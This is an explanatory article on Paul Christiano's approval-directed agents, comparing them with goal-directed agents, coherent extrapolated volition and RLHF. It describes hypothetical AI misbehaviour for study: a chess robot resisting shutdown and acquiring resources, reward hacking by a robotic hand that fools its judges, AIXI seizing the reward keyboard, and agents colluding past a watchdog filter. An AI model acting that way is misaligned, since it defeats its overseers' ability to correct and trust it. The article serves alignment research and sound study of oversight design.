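# Approval-directed agents and the choice of human approval over idealized values

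## Two answers to the question of what an AI should aim at

An approval-directed agent is an AI system that takes, at each step, the action it expects a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. The computer scientist Paul Christiano proposed the idea in December 2014. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. Christiano questioned the assumption, shared by most writers in the field at the time, that a powerful AI would pursue some goal and that safety research had to find the right one. Three years later he was the lead author of the paper that popularized reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that AI companies later used for their chatbots. People have argued since about how much the proposal influenced the method.

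### Why early writers expected AI to have goals

A goal-directed agent picks the actions whose predicted outcomes best serve a fixed goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 conference talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would become this kind of agent, whatever techniques its makers used.

The argument starts from economics, where a utility function assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and fuel without ever ending up anywhere better by their own standards. A theorem that Omohundro traces to John von Neumann shows that an agent is open to losses of this sort unless it behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Markets and natural selection remove only the inconsistencies that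 a rival is currently exploiting. A machine that can inspect and rewrite its own code could look for all of them in advance, and Omohundro expected such a machine to keep removing them until it was a consistent maximizer.

Omohundro then asked what a maximizer would do if its utility function were only about chess. A robot can't play chess while unplugged, so plans that end with someone pulling the plug score badly, and a robot that picks the best-scoring plan will pick one that keeps the power on. Plans that acquire hardware score well because more hardware means more and better chess. Nobody has to program the robot to value survival or resources. Years later, in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) summarized the argument as "being turned off means that you play no chess" and complained that very smart people still resisted it.

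The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave these ideas their standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as surviving and keeping its final goal unchanged. An agent that will have a different goal tomorrow will do less tomorrow to achieve the goal it has today. Bostrom qualified both theses. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, not which are easy to build, and an agent would sometimes have reason to change its own final goal, for example to make a believable promise.

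Omohundro's argument has a gap because the theorem requires an agent's choices to be consistent but doesn't restrict what they are based on. An agent that ranked its actions by someone else's considered opinion of them could also be perfectly consistent, and it would have no goal like winning at chess to protect.

### Why a slightly wrong goal looked dangerous

These writers worried about goals because the people who specify a goal tend to leave things out. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) observed that when a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* < *n* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad. For example, a building controller whose only objective is a low energy bill will let the tenants freeze, since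 heating costs money and the objective doesn't include warmth. Russell compared the situation to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. In a more extreme example from Yudkowsky (2004), *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an AI trained to make humans smile might acquire a goal that it could satisfy by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

Many early writers held that human values are complex, meaning that no short list of rules captures them, and fragile, meaning that losing one small part can ruin the whole. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* gives the usual analogy, that dialing nine of ten digits correctly does not connect you to a person who is 90% similar to your friend, though this does not prove the claim. *Superintelligence 14*, written by the organizer of an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, described the degree of fragility as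 controversial. It pointed out that the famous disasters show only that a few people thinking for a short time had not produced a watertight specification, which leaves open what a thousand researchers could do in a decade.

The alarm depended on both fragility and goal preservation. A slightly wrong goal is an ordinary bug if people can correct it next week. It becomes a catastrophe if small errors are ruinous and the machine has both a reason to stop people from correcting them and enough ability to do so.

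### The first answer: idealized values

If nobody can write down what is good, designers might still be able to specify a procedure for finding out and leave the AI the hard intellectual work of carrying it out. Bostrom called this indirect normativity, and his *Superintelligence* (2014) presented it as a response to the fact that "we may not know what we truly want". It contrasts with direct specification, whose best-known example is Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics.

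In most versions the procedure refers to idealized values, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and reasoned better. For example, a friend might ask you for the orange juice in the refrigerator without knowing, as you do, that it is poisonous. If your friend knew, they would ask for something else, so handing over the juice would not be helping. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives this example and sets out the most developed proposal of this type.

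That proposal is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004. "Volition" is Yudkowsky's word for what the friend wants in the sense that excludes the poison, as opposed to what the friend said. To extrapolate it is to work out what a person would want under better conditions, such as knowing more facts, having had time to consider more arguments, and being more like the person they wish to be. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who has decided to kill an acquaintance, Steve, and who sincerely says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact Fred hates Steve, and his stated reason is a rationalization. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified at the plan if his hatred faded. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

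The word "coherent" means that the AI would combine everyone's extrapolated wishes and act only where they agree. Nearly everyone, however well informed, would object to a machine turning people into paperclips, so the AI should prevent that. People might never agree about pizza toppings, so it should leave those alone. Agreement would depend on how strong and clear preferences are as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. It should also take less agreement to block something than to bring it about. Where the extrapolation becomes too unpredictable, Yudkowsky wanted a young AI to leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else shut down safely, rather than guess.

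Much of CEV's appeal was that it avoids both locking in current values and letting them drift. Arbital's article suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their own values, the world might have been stuck with glorious deaths in battle. Any fixed list of values written today could look as bad to later generations. Letting values drift would not solve this, because not every change is an improvement. CEV was meant to provide a test of improvement that people who disagree about values could accept in advance, much as two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron can agree on how to measure it.

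CEV's supporters did not think that anyone should build it soon. The same article describes CEV as far too complicated for a first attempt at advanced AI and recommends starting with a system that carries out limited tasks. Yudkowsky also warned that, at least between people, nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree on hearing the explanation. Under CEV, the machine is still a goal-directed agent, as in the older picture, but its goal is far more sophisticated.

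### The second answer: approval

In the text that survives as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano proposes an agent that ranks its options by how highly its overseer, the person whose judgement guides it, would rate each action after long thought, rather than by how good the outcomes would be. In chess, a goal-directed agent plays the move most likely to win, while an approval-directed agent plays the move the overseer would judge best, which may be a weaker one. Christiano regarded this as a close relative of indirect normativity, since it also relies on human judgement instead of spelling out what is good. But the overseer has a smaller task, because they can start with the action the agent is about to take, whereas evaluating outcomes directly would require them to be equipped, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future of the universe.

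### Learning from human judgements

Neither answer came with a way to train a real system. The methods that later filled this gap came from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a higher score. For example, a program can learn backgammon by playing many games. The score is called the reward, and in backgammon it might be one point for a win and nothing for a loss. The rule the system learns for choosing what to do is called the policy, and in backgammon it determines which move to play in each position.

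Reinforcement learning was developed on problems where success has a clear definition. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, give the example of using as little energy as possible in a physical system. A helpful answer to someone worried about a tax bill has no such definition. But people can usually say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF builds a reward from such judgements.

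Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, break the method into three steps:

- People compare samples of the system's behaviour. A worker reads two replies to the tax question, say, and marks the better one.
- The developers train a reward model, a second system that predicts how humans would score a piece of behaviour. Shown a new pair of replies, it should give the higher number to the one that people would pick.
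- The developers then use reinforcement learning to adjust the policy so that its replies earn high scores from the reward model, often with a penalty for straying too far from the original system.

In practice, developers repeat the cycle. Casper and colleagues reported that by 2023 it had become the central method for refining the leading language models after their initial training on text.

The weak point is reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores highly but that the designers would reject if they understood it. Omohundro described a simple form in his 2008 talk. If a chess robot's utility is the number in an internal register that counts its wins, the robot can raise the number without playing. The problem remains when humans judge the behaviour. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues recount, researchers used human feedback to train a robotic hand to grasp an object. The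 judges saw only flat images of the scene, so the hand learned to win their approval by moving between the viewer and the object, where it looked as if it were reaching the object.

Casper and colleagues conclude from cases like this that reward models learn from what people approve of rather than what is actually good, and that training can exploit any difference between the two. They call this one of the fundamental limitations of RLHF, meaning that a method that overcame it would no longer be RLHF.

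### Three views of the move to approval

The change from idealized values to human approval can be read in very different ways. Christiano himself saw approval as a deliberate route to good values. Simple overseers would supervise simple agents, the agents would help make the overseers more capable, and the two would grow in parallel. He expected this to lead to good values, provided that the early overseers approve of handing over to more powerful ones and can recognize a real improvement.

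Critics of the proposal answer that it leaves unsolved the hard problem of what makes an overseer's judgement trustworthy, especially when the overseer is reviewing the action of a more intelligent agent. If the judgement is faulty, an agent that predicts it accurately will reproduce the fault.

The harshest criticism applies less to the 2014 proposal than to the later practice of training on preference feedback, which on this view gave up on values altogether. Workers choose between replies, a model is fitted to their choices, and no one asks what the workers would want on reflection. Lambert and colleagues offer some support for this view. They describe reward models as targets for optimization rather than accurate representations of human values, and they note that some economists doubt whether preferences can be measured at all, since people also have preferences about their own preferences.

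## How an approval-directed agent chooses what to do

Christiano explained the proposal with two characters, a human overseer called Hugh and an AI agent called Arthur. Write *R*(*a*) for the rating, between 0 and 1, that Hugh would give to action *a* if he considered it at length. Arthur's rule is then:

chosen action = argmaxₐ E[*R*(*a*)]

E[*R*(*a*)] is the expected rating of action *a*, the average of the ratings Hugh might give it, weighted by how likely Arthur thinks each one is. The argmax is the action with the highest expected rating.

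A goal-directed agent uses a very similar formula, with a score for the outcome in place of Hugh's rating of the action. Outcomes also affect Arthur's choices, since Christiano wanted Hugh to rate actions higher when Hugh expects them to turn out better. But outcomes matter only as far as Hugh would foresee them, so Hugh's ability limits Arthur's.

Christiano returned to the rule several times on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, a collection of about forty posts that he described as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". Some details changed from post to post, and he called the details he gave in 2014 "illustrative at best".

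### Ratings that Hugh would give if asked

Hugh hardly ever rates anything, because Arthur predicts what Hugh would say and acts on the prediction. In the original text on Arbital, Christiano imagined Hugh relaxing on the beach while many agents like Arthur worked. Unlike a real supervisor, the Hugh in the prediction can spend hours on a decision that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, and he can use powerful computers, a staff of assistants or hindsight.

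A related post, *Human in counterfactual loop*, explains how this could work in practice for a system that buys and sells assets. A simple rule, such as buying whatever is likely to cost more tomorrow, will sometimes lead to bad purchases, because buying an asset might cause legal trouble or someone might freeze it. A person who approved every trade would catch such cases but would slow the system down greatly. Christiano instead proposes that the system flip a heavily biased coin before each decision. If it comes up heads, which might happen 0.001% of the time, a human reviews the case and gives feedback, possibly long after the trade. Whether it comes up heads or tails, the system acts on its prediction of what the human would say if it came up heads. At that rate, a system that made a million trades a day would consult its overseer about ten times a day.

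These few consultations give the system something definite to predict. It can't foresee how the coin will land, so it has to predict what the human will say if the coin lands on heads. Occasionally the human does answer, and the prediction can be checked against that answer.

Christiano saw two reasons not to reduce the probability of asking the overseer to zero. An overseer who is never asked anything may forget how to do the job, and a weak system needs many real answers to learn from, though a more sophisticated one could manage with very few. For example, someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess how the speaker would react to a plan that involves dropping them, without having seen any boxes fall.

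The arrangement depends heavily on how well Arthur predicts Hugh. If the predictions are good, a bad decision is either a rare prediction error or a mistake that Hugh would have made himself. Otherwise, Arthur will make mistakes that Hugh would have caught. Christiano suggested that in some cases people could measure prediction quality by recording the circumstances of a decision, having someone deliberate about it at length, and checking whether the AI or a human had better predicted the result.

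### Three ways to define approval

To build Arthur, a programmer has to specify what "the rating Hugh would give" refers to. *Abstract approval-direction*, which Christiano wrote roughly a year after the original 2014 proposal, notes that a formal definition would have to cover both who the overseer is and what counts as reflection. The original proposal considers three cases, which differ in how many concepts the machine shares with its programmers.

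The easiest case is a machine that understands ordinary language and can assign a probability to any sentence. The programmer can ask it what Hugh would answer if he understood the current situation, were asked how good action *a* is on a scale from 0 to 1, and had a few hours to decide. The program asks this about each possible action and takes the one with the highest expected answer. To replace Hugh with a more capable overseer, the programmer only has to edit the question.

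Christiano specified a few hours of thought rather than a few centuries because a person who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or might become convinced that they were living in a simulation. It is much easier to predict what someone would say after an afternoon at their desk under normal conditions, and an afternoon leaves less time for strange lines of thought.

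The opposite extreme is a machine that can assess only perfectly precise statements, such as that a particular algorithm returns output *y* on input *x*. The programmer would then have to define Hugh and his deliberation mathematically. Christiano had sketched such definitions elsewhere. He was "pretty hesitant" about them, though he found it encouraging to make any progress in such an extreme case. He expected real systems to fall between these two extremes, sharing some human concepts but not others.

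In the third case, the machine has no definition of approval and has to learn what it is from examples. Christiano numbered the agent's steps and wrote approval[*T*](*a*) for Hugh's rating of action *a* at step *T*. The agent then works in a cycle:

- At step *T*, Arthur takes the action with the highest expected approval[*T*](*a*).
- The step counter goes up by one, and Arthur records what its sensors now show.
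- Hugh may enter a rating for any action at any step, including actions that Arthur considered but did not take.
- Arthur updates its predictions and the cycle starts again.

Christiano was least comfortable with this case in 2014. He later came to think the proposal could work for systems that learn nearly everything through training, which resemble this case more than the other two.

Because Hugh can enter ratings after the fact, a clever enough Arthur will work out that approval[*T*](*a*) is whatever number Hugh eventually types in. That discovery would be alarming in an ordinary reinforcement learner. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action that leads to the most total future reward. If the reward is a number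 that Hugh types, AIXI has a good reason to take over the keyboard, since it could then give itself the maximum reward at every later step.

Arthur doesn't add up ratings over time. When deciding whether to take over the keyboard at step *T*, it ignores the high ratings it could give itself later and considers only how Hugh would rate the takeover. Arthur expects that rating to be low, so it does something else. Christiano concluded that, unlike AIXI, Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments".

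In the same passage, Christiano mentioned the complication that Hugh's future ratings depend on what Arthur does now, so Arthur's predictions of them depend partly on its predictions of its own behaviour. He also saw that someone other than Hugh might be able to enter ratings, and that these could influence Arthur as soon as Arthur expected them. He thought the scheme "quite a lot better than AIXI" but would not have wanted to use it when the stakes were high.

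### Choosing the numbers

Even after approval is defined, Hugh must decide what ratings to give. If Arthur always knew exactly how Hugh would rate each action, only the order of the ratings would matter. Hugh could give 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, and Arthur would in effect follow his instructions. But when Arthur is unsure how Hugh would rate an action, the same ratings can lead to disaster.

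In Christiano's example, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur also believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose the alternative is a detour, and Hugh gives 1 to whichever action is actually better and 0 to the other. Arthur then expects a rating of 0.99 for driving across and 0.01 for the detour, so it drives across. This rating scheme is flawed because Hugh gives a fatal crossing the same rating as a needless detour, so Arthur picks the action most likely to be best, however bad the result will be if Arthur is wrong.

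One remedy is for Hugh to give ratings that reflect how good or bad each result would be. Suppose that he gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0, and the detour 0.995 whether or not the bridge would have held. Arthur still expects 0.99 for driving across, but that is now less than the detour's 0.995, so it takes the detour. A rating of 0.95 for the detour would not be enough:

| How Hugh rates | Action | If the bridge is sound (99%) | If it will collapse (1%) | Expected rating |
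| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for the better action, 0 for the other | Drive across | 1 | 0 | **0.99** |
| | Detour | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| By result, with the detour at 0.995 | Drive across | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| | Detour | 0.995 | 0.995 | **0.995** |
| By result, with the detour at 0.95 | Drive across | 1 | 0 | **0.99** |
| | Detour | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In general, if the chance of collapse is *p* and Hugh rates the detour *d*, Arthur takes the detour when *d* is greater than 1 − *p*. If Hugh rates the detour 0.95, he is treating it as a twentieth as bad as a collapse, relative to a safe crossing, and Arthur will cross whenever the risk of collapse is below 5%. Someone rating by feel might well consider 0.95 an excellent mark for a detour. But to keep Arthur off a bridge with a 1% chance of killing someone, Hugh has to rate the detour above 0.99, which means paying attention to the third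 decimal place.

Another remedy is for Hugh to rate the decision by what Arthur knew at the time. Hugh then rates driving across highly only if Arthur *knows* that the bridge is safe. Since Arthur has a 1% doubt, Hugh would give it a lower rating even if he himself knew the bridge was safe. Arthur can predict this, so it takes the detour.

Christiano thought Hugh should probably use both remedies. To rate Arthur by what it knew, Hugh has to find out what it knew. If he gets that wrong, the size of the penalty for a collapse still gives Arthur a reason to be careful. Both remedies are easier to apply if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

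An example in *Abstract approval-direction* shows how much Hugh has to know to do this. An AI has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Hugh only has to work out which box is more likely to contain it, given the AI's evidence and time to think, so he doesn't have to find out where it is. If he uses at least as much evidence as the AI and thinks for at least as long, the AI will do just as well by predicting his opinion as by trying to predict where the diamond is.

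Hugh can also use his ratings to guard against Arthur's overconfidence. Christiano suggested that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes give the best rating to stopping to consult the real Hugh, even if Arthur already knows what he wants. Arthur will then also ask in some cases where it wrongly believes it knows.

### Approving of thoughts as well as actions

To predict Hugh's ratings, Arthur has to choose what to think about. It might run a particular calculation because the result will help it make a better prediction. But then Arthur has the goal of predicting Hugh's ratings accurately, and it chooses its thoughts to serve that goal. An agent whose behavior looks approval-directed could therefore be goal-directed internally. Christiano considered this the most important question for further research on the proposal.

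His solution, internal approval-direction, was to apply the same rule to Arthur's thinking. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would highly rate the decision to run it. In a chess program, for example, Hugh's approval could govern which lines of play the program examines as well as which move it makes.

Hugh makes mistakes, and he might rate some actions highly only because he doesn't understand them. An agent that searches for the highest-rated action by any means available may find one of these and take it. The later post *Concrete approval-directed agents* gives the example of an AI that looks for unknown security flaws it could use to get the maximum rating. A human who could see this search would disapprove of it, so an internally approval-directed agent presumably would not start it.

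Christiano later formalized the choice. Let *V*(*a*) be the overseer's considered opinion of the final action *a*. A designer could make every internal step aim at a final action with a high *V*(*a*), which would be simple but is how a goal-directed system works. Alternatively, each internal decision *i* could have its own function *V*ᵢ, which ranks the options for that decision by what the overseer would think of them. Christiano preferred the second design wherever it was possible, but he doubted that current training methods could achieve it, because they adjust a system's internal workings mainly according to the quality of its final output. He was not very worried about the first design, since a low score would still rule out a bad final action.

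One objection to internal approval-direction is that Hugh can misjudge a step of reasoning as well as an action. The idea helps to the extent that people judge single steps better than finished plans. They seem to do so when the step is a search for security flaws, which looks suspicious whatever it finds. It is less clear that they do when a long chain of steps each look harmless. Christiano noted that an agent with approval-directed parts might make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and he regarded this as an advantage because the whole agent could then be more capable than its overseer.

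This approach also risks an infinite regress. If Arthur needs Hugh's approval for each step of its thinking, it has to predict whether Hugh would approve of the step. Making that prediction takes further steps, each of which would also need approval. At the lowest level, a computer moves a number from one register to another, and it can't consult a model of Hugh before every such move because running the model requires the same kind of move.

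Christiano answered that the regress has to stop somewhere in any agent, including a goal-directed one. A chess computer moves a number between registers because that is the next instruction in its program, not because it has worked out that doing so will help it win. A programmer chose the program because it helps to win. Similarly, Arthur can follow fixed instructions and rules of thumb without thinking about Hugh, provided someone chose or refined them so that Hugh would approve of the overall behaviour. This removes the regress but blurs the line between approval-directed and goal-directed agents. Christiano accepted that both would often use the same rules of thumb, and that the difference would then lie in how designers think about the whole system and what they try to keep constant as they build it.

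He also gave a small example from his own work of what an approval-directed component might look like. He had recently written a function that used a simple rule to choose between two methods for the next step of a calculation, and the rule performed only moderately well. He could instead have labelled some cases "use method A" and others "use method B" and trained a model to predict his labels. The program could then have used the model to decide which method to apply and when to ask him for more examples. He admitted that this might not always be the easy way to build a component, because there is much more data about what leads to what than about what a particular person approves of.

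### A version that programmers could build

*Concrete approval-directed agents* turns the idea into a training procedure. It assumes that programmers already have a powerful algorithm for reinforcement learning in separate rounds. Two independent learners, A and B, use this algorithm. A proposes actions and B looks for proposals that deserve a challenge. In outline, the human overseer reviews a small random share of A's proposals and gives each a score from −1 to 1. In detail, each decision goes like this:

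1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases the system takes the action and moves on to the next decision.
2. In the other 1%, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B doesn't challenge it, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B does challenge it, the overseer examines the proposal. The overseer can call on any number of other approval-directed agents to find possible faults and weigh them up. These helpers follow the same procedure, except that B gets a chance to challenge everything they propose.
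4. A scores 1 if the proposal seems good and −1 if it doesn't. B scores 1 if the challenge was appropriate and −1 if it wasn't.
5. The system sets the proposal aside without acting on it and asks A for a new one.

The overseer therefore judges very few proposals. Out of 100,000, about 1,000 would reach B, and if B challenged one in twenty of these, the overseer would judge 50. The scores also discourage B from challenging everything. If B estimates a probability *p* that the overseer will agree with a challenge, its expected score for making one is *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. This is better than the 0 it gets for not challenging only when *p* is more than one half.

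Although the overseer sees few proposals, A learns to propose whatever would score highest if the overseer did score it. The random draw comes after A has made its proposal, so A can't behave well only when it will be checked. Rounds without a score don't count as failures or successes in A's training. The score a proposal would get has the same role as the predicted rating in the 2014 rule.

The same procedure can cover some of what A remembers. A's available actions could include writing down information that might be useful later or forgetting part of its history, and the overseer would judge these like any other action.

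Christiano called the helpers in step 3 critical because the overseer must be able to see what is wrong with a very capable learner's proposal. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes related work by Christiano and Ajeya Cotra on linking approval-directed agents in a hierarchy, so that the human at the top can give more accurate approval. Even with help, the overseer needs good explanations, so A has to be nearly as good at explaining why an action is right as at choosing one. A also must not be able to find useless actions that nobody can successfully criticize.

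Christiano would count the approach as a success if an approval-directed agent could do any task that people can automate, at not much greater cost and in a way its overseer is happy with. For example, if developers could train an AI to design a rocket whenever a rocket was the best way to make more paperclips, they should be able to get a rocket from an approval-directed version of the same system, without unwelcome side effects. He emphasized that programmers could implement his procedure immediately, which was unusual for a proposal meant to keep working as AI became more powerful. He did not expect their first attempts to perform well in most areas.

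The procedure relies on a kind of training that Christiano originally thought unsuitable. In 2014 he doubted that anyone could produce an approval-directed agent by black-box search, in which designers try many systems and select those that behave well, without understanding how they work. Data about approval would be scarce. The search would also favour systems that aimed to score highly on whatever test of approval the designers used. And a system that sought approval during the tests might not do so elsewhere, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliably pursue it.

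Christiano withdrew this conclusion in a note he later added. He now thought that powerful black-box search could probably produce approval-directed agents, and so could stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, which improves them through many small adjustments. His priority had become making the idea work in that setting or finding out exactly what prevented it.

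Christiano did not answer his earlier reasons one by one in the note, and his worry about internal workings also applies to the concrete version. The overseer scores what A proposes but has no direct say in how A arrives at it, so the procedure lacks the protection that internal approval-direction was meant to provide. Christiano recognized this, and his problems for further research included whether user feedback could shape a system's internal processes as well as its outward behaviour.

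Christiano also dropped a safeguard from an earlier version. He had recommended that the overseer never look at the output of A or B directly, but first pass it through a "watchdog", a filtering algorithm C that was slightly less intelligent than A and B. He later realized that A and B might implicitly communicate with C, in which case C's limited intelligence would not guarantee how it would behave. B or another approval-directed agent might as well do the filtering. He remarked that the watchdog's failure "may serve as a bad omen of surprises to come".

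## Why Christiano chose approval over idealized values

In April 2012, more than two years before he proposed approval-directed agents, Christiano tried to define idealized values precisely enough for a machine to pursue them. He explained his later move to approval in a series of posts. Several of his arguments would apply even if someone had fixed the 2012 definition, and he still thought people might later reach idealized values with the help of AI.

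### The definition he wrote first

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) precisely defined a goal that an AI could pursue without any caveats or restrictions and without obviously terrible results. As far as he knew, it was the first precisely specified goal to meet this bar, which he called "not terrible." He did not consider the definition an adequate way to control AI.

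The definition combines two ideas, which Christiano later separated in a reply to the forum question *What is paul-boxing?*. Researchers would first identify a person mathematically by putting them in a box, recording everything that goes in and comes out, and taking the simplest model that fits the record. They would then idealize the person's values by defining what that person would do in an especially favourable environment. Christiano called this second step "explicit" extrapolation and thought it was probably the more important of the two.

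*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post about the version in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, describes a modelled brain that spends centuries thinking about the nature of the good. The AI's utility function is whatever the brain comes up with. Nobody has to run the model for that long. The post compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100), which is exact even though nobody can count them. The AI would have to estimate the brain's conclusion, as mathematicians can estimate the number of primes.

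Another objection in the post is that the builders would have to make ethical choices that appear technical, such as whose brain to model, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. They would also have to decide whether the model should include hunger. Hungry people are less charitable, but people's capacity to suffer seems to be part of what makes them care about others.

In the 2014 text on Arbital, Christiano wrote that his earlier proposal involved "a truly outlandish process of reflection", which made the danger that long thought would change a person's priorities particularly severe. He still believed that indirect normativity covered the most credible proposals for defining a powerful agent's goals, but he objected to its practical difficulties.

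This history is compatible with a retreat, since people abandon things they have tried and failed to do. Christiano's arguments for approval are better evidence that he chose it deliberately.

### Judging an action instead of a future

Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* compares the two targets. Let *U*(*w*) be how good a person would judge a possible world *w* after an idealized process of reflection, and let *U*′(*a*) be how good they would judge an action *a* after the same process. A goal-directed AI would choose the action with the highest E[*U*(*w*) | do(*a*)], the expected rating of the world that results from doing *a*. The alternative is to choose the action with the highest E[*U*′(*a*)].

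To use the first formula, designers need an account of which worlds are likely and of what it means for a world to result from an action. Experts disagree about the second point, for example about whether an agent facing an exact copy of itself should count the copy's choice as a result of its own. With *U*′, designers can leave such questions to the person, who would settle them during the reflection. The AI still has to reason about consequences, but its designers don't have to commit it to one theory of them.

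Both functions refer to idealized reflection, so the change from worlds to actions doesn't by itself lower the standard of judgement. But Christiano also claimed that judging actions allows a lower standard. A whole future may cover billions of years and, as he put it in *Abstract approval-direction*, include worlds as alien to us as we would be to the first farmers. People would probably have to learn more than humanity now knows, become much wiser, and resolve every open question about what kind of society they want before they could judge such a future. An overseer only needs to know what the AI knows to judge an action well enough to guide it, as in the case of the two boxes.

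The argument depends on the fact that an AI can't act on consequences it can't anticipate. If neither Hugh, the overseer, nor Arthur, the agent, can foresee that a new road will start a war in two hundred years, Hugh's ignorance doesn't make Arthur's choice any worse. But if Arthur can foresee the war and Hugh can't, Hugh is no longer an adequate judge. So the more capable the agent is, the more capable its overseer must be. In 2014 Christiano wrote that an overseer who could evaluate the entire future was "probably impractical overkill" for the agents that people would build soon. His argument is strongest for those agents, and it works for much more capable ones only if the overseer can foresee what they can.

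Using approval was also more practical. Nobody can carry out centuries of reflection, but people can spend a week examining a decision with the help of existing AI systems. A system can then learn to reproduce their conclusions through supervised learning. Christiano thought this turned a very speculative scheme into "something we could literally build today". But the reflection is more limited, and he called it a big open question whether a human would learn enough in a week to evaluate the AI's decisions.

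### Leaving decisions open

A goal-directed AI with the wrong goal may never correct the mistake on its own. In his 2014 proposal, Christiano extended this worry to a bad decision theory, bad starting beliefs and a bad attitude towards infinity. He added that it was hard to know what else designers might fix in place by accident.

Suppose an AI multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, and someone tells it that a certain ritual has a one in a trillion chance of producing infinite happiness. A trillionth of infinity is still infinite, so the AI would devote everything it had to the ritual. An approval-directed agent could make the same calculation, but it would predict that Hugh, its human overseer, would reject the plan. Christiano claimed this protection only for consequences that people would recognize as repugnant. Hugh could still approve actions that looked reasonable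 but resulted from a mistake in decision theory.

CEV was also meant to avoid locking in present values, but its designers would have had to settle the extrapolation procedure in advance. An approval-directed agent can replace its decision procedure, its way of reasoning and its overseer if the current overseer approves. It will also look for flaws in its own design if people want it to. Bostrom had argued that agents tend to protect their final goals from change. Christiano's agent would protect its approval-directed design only if Hugh approved of doing so.

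Hugh will change as he learns more. Christiano saw this as an advantage and wrote that the overseer is not stable "but the overseer's values are". He gave no argument that the values are stable, though much depends on it. He feared that centuries of reflection would change a person's priorities, but a long series of small changes to the overseer might change them too. The small changes, however, would happen in the real world, where people could examine each one before going on.

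### Ambitious and narrow value learning

An AI could also learn what people value by studying them. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes a range of ways to do this, from narrow to ambitious. In ambitious value learning, an AI learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, it could go on pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization that people would have wanted. Over the next few months or years, it might also pursue very different subgoals from the person's own, because it had concluded they would better achieve what the person really wants.

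An AI that does narrow value learning learns the subgoals a person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without creating new ones. It might correct something the person would recognize as a mistake, but it wouldn't replace their plans with its own. Christiano thought that most people concerned with AI safety had ambitious value learning in mind, while more practical researchers meant the narrow kind.

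Christiano doubted that anyone knew how to do ambitious value learning, even with unlimited computing power. In a post on what he called the easy goal inference problem, he imagined that researchers had such power and a complete table of what a person would do after any possible series of observations. They would only have to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and he thought even this problem was wide open.

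People make mistakes, so their behaviour doesn't always show what they want. A man might pay for a gym membership every year and never go. A complete table of his behaviour would predict exactly what he will do next January, but it wouldn't show whether he wants to be fit and is bad at getting out of the house, or doesn't care about fitness and likes to feel that he has signed up. An AI that made him exercise would help him in the first case and bully him in the second. To tell the cases apart, researchers need a theory of his mistakes as well as a record of his behaviour.

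More data and better prediction don't provide this theory. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets an AI imitate them but doesn't show how to do better than they do, because the model includes their errors. The methods of the time treated errors as random noise around sensible choices. Christiano thought this could be good enough for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolution shaped. If researchers did find a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing, he expected it to be something like reproductive success rather than the values they were looking for.

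This argument counts against inferring idealized values from behaviour. It is weaker against the 2012 definition, in which the person would have centuries to correct their own mistakes. Christiano thought explicit reflection was more promising than inference from behaviour, but it led to the outlandish process.

Narrow value learning avoids much of the difficulty, and Christiano argued that it could achieve more than it seemed. People have many clear intermediate goals, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources, and better understanding the world and their own wishes. An AI could use all its ingenuity to pursue these goals. People would then control the resources and could decide later how to use them.

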